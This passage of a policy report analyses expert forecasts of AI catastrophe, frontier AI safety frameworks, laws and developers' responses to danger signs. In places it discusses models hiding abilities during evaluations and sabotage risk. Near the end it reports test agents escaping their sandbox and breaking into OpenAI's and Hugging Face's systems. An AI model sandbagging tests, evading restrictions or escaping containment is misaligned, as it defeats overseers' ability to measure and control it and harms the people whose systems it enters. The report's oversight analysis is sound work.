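Selection could have a similar effect. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited from their database or through nominations, 163, or 20 per cent, completed the survey. Suppose 200 of 1,000 experts think the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent and the rest think it is 5 per cent, so the true average is 10 per cent. If 40 per cent of the worried experts reply but only 15 per cent of the others do, the overall response rate is also 20 per cent, but the respondents' average is 15 per cent. Nobody knows whether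 the real invitations had this effect, and no response rate is available for volunteers who used the public form. Letting participants rate only their own specialities may have raised the estimates further, since people often specialise in what worries them.

The study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk take catastrophe seriously and expect precautions to help, but it cannot establish how often such catastrophes would happen. Several rounds of discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but a panel that shares a mistaken assumption may only become more confident in it.

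According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The C/L rule better shows what follows if that figure is wrong. In the panel's estimates, pragmatic precautions lower the risk from dangerous capabilities by 9.5 percentage points. At $100 billion, the smallest loss counted as catastrophic, that reduction is worth $9.5 billion. If the panel overestimated the probabilities with and without precautions tenfold, it is still worth $950 million. Cheap precautions would therefore be justified even if the estimates were much too high, but very expensive ones would be justified only if the loss were much greater than $100 billion or the panel were roughly right.

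### Forecasters with lower estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts alongside "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and has generally obtained much lower figures. Its first large tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to its *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Saeri and colleagues put such tournaments' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. But the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, so a participant could, without contradiction, have given one of those figures and also a 10 per cent chance of a $100 billion loss.

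In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance of a more specific danger, a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance over five years would be about 1.5 and 7 per cent respectively. Both figures are well below the Delphi panel's 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, but that area also covers computer attacks and autonomous weapons, and has the lower financial threshold.

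Other surveys collect forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reported that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

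Even on the slower forecasts, the danger is not negligible. The experts also gave a 25 per cent chance that, if AGI came this century, it would come by 2039. Multiplying that by the 80 per cent chance that it comes this century gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, well within the period for which governments now plan sea defences. However, the experts were forecasting what other panellists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist, and the institute has had to correct an earlier report because of how it framed a question of this kind. AGI might also arrive without a catastrophe, and 57.5 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But a catastrophe might not require AGI, since the epidemic forecasts concern a much narrower ability.

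### Errors in both directions

Forecasters of both kinds have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most participants in the epidemic study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025.

The pattern recurred in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, which tests AI models. METR measures software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

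The same forecasters have been too alarmed about what people can do with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Over eight weeks, the novices tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards removed.

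| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. This is a reason to be cautious about the Delphi panel, whose members also judged their own specialities, though with only 17 virologists the difference could be due to chance. The trial was also small. If its groups were about equal in size, around five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

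After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Even the initial 0.3 per cent was well below what experts in the earlier study had predicted. They had said the risk would rise to 1.5 per cent once AI matched the virologists, which it had done before this second survey began. The two groups contained different people, but the comparison suggests that people may overestimate how much they will change their minds. A trigger that depends on expert alarm could therefore come late, even if the experts have said beforehand what ought to alarm them.

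Forecasters underestimated the models' test scores and overestimated how much the models would help beginners in a laboratory. The catastrophe estimates depend on both, so these errors do not show whether the estimates are too low or too high.

### The case that the danger is in plain view

China's vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, applied Wucker's term to AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. According to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he said that AI governance would become a "gray rhino" if countries were left to compete in a disorderly way. He compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe accelerating without knowing that the brakes work. Wucker had called AI an "unidentified" rhino eight years earlier, while Ding specifically identified the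 competition between countries as the danger.

He was also promoting his government's position that the United Nations should play the central role in writing the rules. But the Delphi panel, whose members were mostly from Europe and North America, gave competition the same average severity as the two most dangerous uses and abilities of AI. The competition is easier to observe than most of the harms it might cause, because companies announce their models and investments. A company that delays a release to make it safer bears the cost itself, while everybody shares the benefit. On this view, waiting until people agree on exactly which disaster to expect would repeat the mistake made before September 2001.

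The argument is a strong reason to watch the competition and limit it where doing so has little downside. It is weaker as a forecast, since competition also pushes companies to make reliable products, and many technological races have ended without a catastrophe. Completing the case requires showing that a particular failure is likely and that ordinary safeguards would not stop it.

### The case for general resilience

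Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody has shown that the most extreme AI catastrophes are foreseeable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. A new ability developed in a laboratory changes the world only after companies build products around it and people reorganise their work, which usually takes decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine, so there should be time to find and correct faults.

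Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. Pandemics are different because they have happened, and the uncertainty is about when the next will come. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help in many possible futures, such as better computer security, incident reporting and technical expertise in government. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because it would leave society dependent on a small number of companies.

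The Active Site trial fits their distinction between ability and use fairly well. Their position also resembles that of a planner who waits for a survey before spending, and both are weaker if disaster may strike first. AI has reached milestones sooner than forecasters predicted, which is a reason to expect less time for correction. This holds even if hospitals adopt AI slowly, because someone can use it to attack a computer network without waiting for them.

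Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superhuman AI arriving within a few years, agreed that very general and capable AI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon. They also agreed that governments should get better at tracking what AI companies are doing.

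Some precautions should appeal to both sides. Experts in the epidemic study put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and harder to misuse, and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year. Screening DNA orders would also help against someone who had learned the methods from a textbook. Like more efficient water use around the IJsselmeer, screening is a first step that people can accept while disagreeing about later steps.

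### Harms that nobody has imagined

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues doubt that either side has a full list of what could go wrong. Their paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and has to estimate how often a drug causes it. But analysts of frontier AI cannot yet list the events whose probabilities they would estimate. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible, which Taleb named the Lucretius problem. TEPCO's written records, which included few tsunamis, encouraged the same assumption.

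The remedy Carpenter and colleagues propose has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium through Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would then combine the estimates, publish them and repeat the process with a new scenario. The two groups are separate so that the people who invent a disaster do not also judge how likely it is.

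In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected annual loss = sum over all types of event of (events per year × average loss)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that small AI accidents happen twice a year and cost $50 million each. An analyst who looks only at past events would expect losses of $100 million a year. If underwriters then consider a $100 billion scenario and give it a one in 200 chance each year, they add $500 million to the expected annual loss. The estimate rises sixfold without any new accident. Scenarios can also reassure people, because working through the details may show that an alarming outcome requires several unlikely steps.

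The underwriters would still be guessing, because they would have no past claims to check their estimates against. Detail can also mislead, since people often find a vivid story more believable even though each added detail makes it less probable. Nobody can tell from a growing collection of scenarios how many remain unimagined. To the extent that Carpenter and colleagues are right, some AI catastrophes would be black swans. Dangers already identified, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, still need specific plans.

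### Attention and preparation

By autumn 2026, AI risk was getting a lot of attention. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned the UN Security Council about the danger, and that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

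People can pay attention to a danger and still fail to prepare for it, as bankers did with Argentina's debt in 2001. Public warnings do make it harder to claim later that no one could have seen the danger. They may also make preparation easier, if leaders who have publicly acknowledged a danger find it harder to silence staff who report it.

The Delphi study offers some evidence that preparation was inadequate in late 2025. Participants expected pragmatic, cost-effective precautions to reduce harm in all 24 areas, which implies that companies and governments had not yet taken them. However, participants imagined different precautions, because the researchers deliberately kept the description brief. Almost anyone asked to compare a world with precautions to one without them would also rate the first as less risky.

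Participants also thought that AI users and the general public were most exposed to harm, while governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were mainly responsible for preventing it. Aviation and medicine have a similar split, but there laws and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act. With AI those laws are new or missing, and developers and governments can each wait for the other to act.

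Even attention from the top of government may not last long enough to produce a working plan, as the unfinished work after Exercise Cygnus showed.

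## What analyses of AI developers' safety frameworks find

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks are AI's closest equivalent to the rules for failing banks or the trigger levels in a flood plan. Researchers who compared them with risk management in older industries found that most frameworks were vague about when a company would act and who could make it stop.

### How a framework works

A framework connects a danger to an action in six steps. One danger covered in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, illustrates how these steps connect.

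1. Threat. Somebody with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, uses an AI model to make and release a chemical or biological weapon.
2. Capability threshold. The model can significantly help such a person do this, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
3. Evaluation. Staff, and sometimes outside experts, test what the model can do.
4. Required safeguard. The company runs filters that block dangerous requests, limits who can bypass them, pays people to find ways round them, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
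5. Decision-maker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
6. Revision. The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and the company publishes a log of what changed.

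The trigger consists of a threshold and an evaluation, and the evaluation is the weaker part. Unlike a river gauge, which shows how high the water is, an evaluation shows only what the testers got the model to do, and others may later get it to do more. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

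### Where if-then commitments came from

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Also in 2024, Holden Karnofsky wrote about this general approach, which he called "if-then commitments".

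At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, according to Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised one but not published it.

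The three oldest frameworks now differ considerably. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. The policy now separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. The OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", and commits the company to halting further development at the Critical level if its safeguards fall short. Google DeepMind's framework from the same period defines "Critical Capability Levels" and pairs them with recommended security levels. It also requires a company body to approve a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, before a general release.

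### One threshold in full

The most demanding threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. The danger is that every other threat could then develop very quickly. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

- Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
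- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably involve the automation of AI research.

Under the policy, "dramatically" means that Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

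Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and also make their methods three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

This is a much higher bar than doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

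At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, and publish reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry. Developers should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to become much more capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard by itself.

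The wording of the threshold has changed several times. In March 2025 Anthropic split an earlier version into two levels, one for automating the work of junior researchers and one for dramatic acceleration. It replaced both in February 2026, then clarified the new wording five weeks later because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, includes a further update. Reviews are supposed to clear up ambiguities, but repeated changes to a threshold make it hard for outsiders to judge how close a company is to reaching it.

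Testing against the threshold has also become harder. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the lower of the two research levels, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have if the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because writing an unnecessary report does far less harm than missing the danger.

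On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the current threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. A document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the earlier document is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading.

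The threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so the company can act before the danger arrives. Capital rules do not require bank regulators to act that early. However, some of the duties attached to the threshold depend on a particular model. The July text requires outside review when a risk report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. On a literal reading, that review is not yet required of a company that has met the threshold only by forecast.

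### How early to set a capability threshold

The lead-time rule for sea defences assumed that the danger grows by the same amount every year. If capability doubles at regular intervals instead, the rule becomes

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that capability doubles every 4 months and a safeguard takes 8 months to build. Capability will double twice during the work, so the developer has to start by the time capability reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. If the danger began with models that could do 40-hour tasks, work on the safeguard would have to begin when they could do 10-hour tasks. Waiting until they could do 20-hour tasks would leave only 4 of the 8 months needed.

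A doubling time of four months is close to recent estimates for software tasks. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI models complete 80 per cent of the time. The last column below uses a slower rate for comparison.

| Time needed | Start at, if capability doubles every 4 months | Start at, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
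| 4 months to build | 50% of the dangerous level | 67% |
| 8 months to build | 25% | 45% |
| 8 months to build, with tests every 3 months | 15% | 34% |
| 8 months to build, with tests every 6 months | 9% | 25% |

Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" meant to keep its tests ahead of its models' growth. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict capabilities confidently enough. In the same update it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush. Better tests may well be worth the delay, but the last two rows show that the trigger should be lower when the interval is longer.

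Developers can also shorten the lead time. Campos and colleagues recommend that, before the final training run, developers model the risks, set the thresholds and work out which safeguards they will need. Only the measurements and a search for unexpected dangers then have to wait for the finished model.

The illustration is simplified, because the length of a software task does not measure danger and a dangerous ability might appear suddenly instead of growing smoothly. Most thresholds are also written in words, such as "significantly help", so a quarter of the threshold cannot be calculated. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for milder safeguards.

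### What the law requires

Governments have started to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", and developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also requires them to reassess the framework at least once a year and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test their models.

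California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and review it every year. The framework must cover models they use only internally, but the law does not require an outside audit. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

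The voluntary agreement of September 2026 between President Trump and six technology companies calls for outside auditors and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it.

Fining a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. In the first year of its framework, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. If it had promised only to test "as appropriate", it would have had no deadline to miss.

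In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its main policy. Anthropic says it wants to keep the main policy focused on the most important measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, calls the compliance document weaker and objects that it contains nothing binding on internal use, in criticisms listed in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

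Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin by pointing to sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53, aggressively filtering biological requests and delaying the Mythos model. Zvi agrees that these were real sacrifices. They are good evidence of the company's intentions, but a written commitment is most useful if those intentions change.

Amodei has since asked for stricter laws. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block those they judged too dangerous. An earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Zvi was unsure it was better than passing no bill.

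### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from Campos and colleagues, who had adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept for each kind of danger. Meta scored 75 per cent on it for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

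The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. A score of zero means a framework does not mention the subject, and 100 per cent means it could hardly do better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on risks and safeguards, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

| | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
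|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row is the most useful because it combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A developer could reach that total, triple the median, by copying its rivals' best promises. The low totals are less informative because the researchers measured a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop.

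Their detailed results can be regrouped under the five parts of a response framework. The criteria do not include money set aside for a pause, so the entry on resources comes from a separate critique, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer.

| Part | What most frameworks lack | The best example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Numbers: eight of the twelve score 10% or less for measurable thresholds | OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
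| Pre-planned action | A firm commitment to stop: eight score 25% or less | Four companies score 50%, Anthropic and OpenAI among them |
| Owner | A named person responsible for each risk: seven score 10% or less | Microsoft delegates the decisions to designated senior executives |
| Resources | Financial plans for a pause | Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and later removed the promise |
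| Review | A schedule for repeating tests: seven score 10% or less | Anthropic set intervals both by time and by growth in computing power |

These scores are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, while a careless one can score well. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The scores also depend on whether a threshold exists but not on where it is set, so a company could set one far too high and still score well.

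The ranking is less reliable than the list of gaps. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, an assessment that also counts things like published research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Assessors can reasonably disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25 per cent or 50, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether a framework contains a number.

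Anthropic's score is also out of date, since it is for *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The current version would probably lose points for its weaker commitment to stop and gain some for its rules on outside review.

### How much risk is too much

Campos and colleagues find it especially worrying when developers state no limit on risk, because the danger can then rise a little with each new model without ever crossing a line. They propose that developers first set a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 1 per cent chance per year of a given disaster. Developers would then use it to derive two measurements, one of how capable the model is and one of how well the safeguards work. Fixing any two of the three determines the third.

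Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to use a model for a serious attack. Without safeguards, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success:

expected attacks = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year

To bring this down to 0.01 a year, the safeguards must stop 95 per cent of the attempts. If a new model raises the chance of success to 2 per cent, they must stop 97.5 per cent. A company that has found in testing that its filters stop only 95 per cent can then see that it should not release the new model.

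None of the twelve frameworks allows this calculation. Stelling and colleagues found that none expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity or set a numerical standard for filters, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed. The calculation would also require estimates that nobody can make with confidence, including how many groups will try. Even so, if a company published its guesses, others could see which one its decision depended on.

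Collman and colleagues, writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further. They examined five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025 and objected that the companies listed the dangers they could foresee but did not estimate the total risk, including from dangers they had missed or failed to detect. Anthropic, for instance, undertook to show that it had not left out any threat that posed a substantial risk. But in the same policy it left out highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the subject well enough, which is a poor reason to exclude a danger from an estimate of total risk.

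The twelve-company study supports them on this point, since no company scored above 10 per cent for having a way to discover new kinds of danger before release. But developers can add to their lists, and Google DeepMind's later framework covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the gap that Collman and colleagues identified at Anthropic.

Their demand for a number that includes unknown dangers is harder to meet, because any such number would be a guess. They accept this, but argue that engineers in mature industries quantify their uncertainty and update the figure as they learn. A guess can justify a cheap precaution, as the Delphi panel's estimates did, but it is much less useful as proof that a model is safe. The ability to afford a pause is one of the few general protections an AI company can have against dangers nobody has imagined, so the removal of Anthropic's promise about its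 finances is a more serious loss than the absence of a number.

Anthropic's current policy partly answers these critics. The company now publishes a report every three to six months assessing the overall risk from its models and explaining whether the benefits justify it. The headings of the August 2026 report grade its claims in words, from "very unlikely" to "somewhat likely". The report also lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. According to Zvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

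Anthropic replies that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will make it safe. It therefore asks for a strong argument in each case, and concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as one.

That defence is stronger for some gaps than for others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's difficulties into three kinds: questions on which there is no scientific consensus, practices that conflict with established risk management, and agreed measures that have not been carried out. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model will not act against its makers, so vague promises there may be honest, but appointing a risk officer or commissioning an audit requires no new science. The scores fit this division. On governance, a company that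 combined the best practices already in use would score 75 per cent, while the median company scores 20 per cent, so most companies have not adopted what their rivals already do. On risk analysis, combining the best practices would yield only 39 per cent.

### Where AI differs from older industries

AI developers set their own risk thresholds, design the tests, judge the results and decide how to respond, whereas in aviation the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. When Silicon Valley Bank's managers breached their own limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the assumptions behind the measurement. AI developers could do the same, and fewer people are in a position to stop them. Seven of the twelve frameworks have nothing on internal audit, and none commits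 the developer to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's newer policy is better on publication because it lets outside reviewers publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them.

Aviation regulators can also check their limit against decades of accident data. AI has no comparable record of losses, and Stelling and colleagues point out that developers may not be able to build one by trial and error, because some harms could be worldwide or irreversible.

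A model might also interfere with test results by hiding its abilities during an evaluation or getting round the restrictions on its use. People reading a river gauge don't have this problem. As models become more capable, a reassuring test result becomes weaker evidence, even though developers need that evidence more.

Finally, a developer that stops may have rivals that continue. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest standards on its own. It argues that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. The argument is plausible, but any developer can use it. If each of five companies creates a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is nearly 10 per cent, yet each can truthfully say that stopping alone would make little difference. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's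 frameworks that let the company consider its competitors' standards, and warned that these could lower standards across the industry.

Anthropic has tried to limit this. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises that, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have anything similar, it will delay its most capable models until it has a strong safety argument. But Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so that condition may rarely hold.

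Prompt corrective action applies to all insured American banks, so a cautious bank does not have to trust its competitors to follow the same rules. A federal law could do the same for American AI developers, but it would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind.

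## How AI developers acted when danger signs appeared

Comparing the frameworks cannot show whether companies follow them. Between May 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to decide what to do about models that might be dangerous. Their frameworks specified some of the responses, but the companies worked out others after something had gone wrong. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies.

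### Safeguards applied as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters and better security for the model's weights. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because its tests had ruled this out for earlier models but not for Opus 4.

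Eight days earlier, Anthropic had relaxed the requirement. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required the security measures to stop theft by employees who could already use the systems that handle the weights. There was a case for the change, because such people are very hard to guard against, but it is a bad sign when a company relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it.

OpenAI acted on similar doubts about its models' biological capabilities. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level, it announced the safeguards it was preparing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites and software for its user, and treated it as High despite having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it also took the precaution of treating a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cyberattacks.

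Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In all three cases, the company acted without waiting for proof. The C/L rule supports this because the actions were fairly cheap. The filters cost money to run and blocked some legitimate requests, but each model still went on sale. The three decisions don't show whether a company would hold back a product it wanted to release.

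### The promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment, a 2023 pledge to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, before having to act on it. The revised policy took effect on 24 February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the main reason was competition. Anthropic also said that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company alone might not be able to achieve some of the security the policy called for at higher levels.

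Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the policy, warned in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A simpler objection is that Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that it would have competitors, and a promise to pause is worth little unless it holds when pausing would set the company back. In Anthropic's favour, withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly, and it may really have been unable to put some of the safeguards in place.

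In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it grades its own progress. It still promises to delay its most capable models if no competitor is close behind. Missing a goal on the roadmap would embarrass the company but would not require it to stop training a model.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

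OpenAI's framework was poorly suited to this danger. It requires safeguards before release at the High level, but requires safeguards to minimise risks during development only at the Critical level. The harm happened while the agents were still in testing and before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never meant to release.

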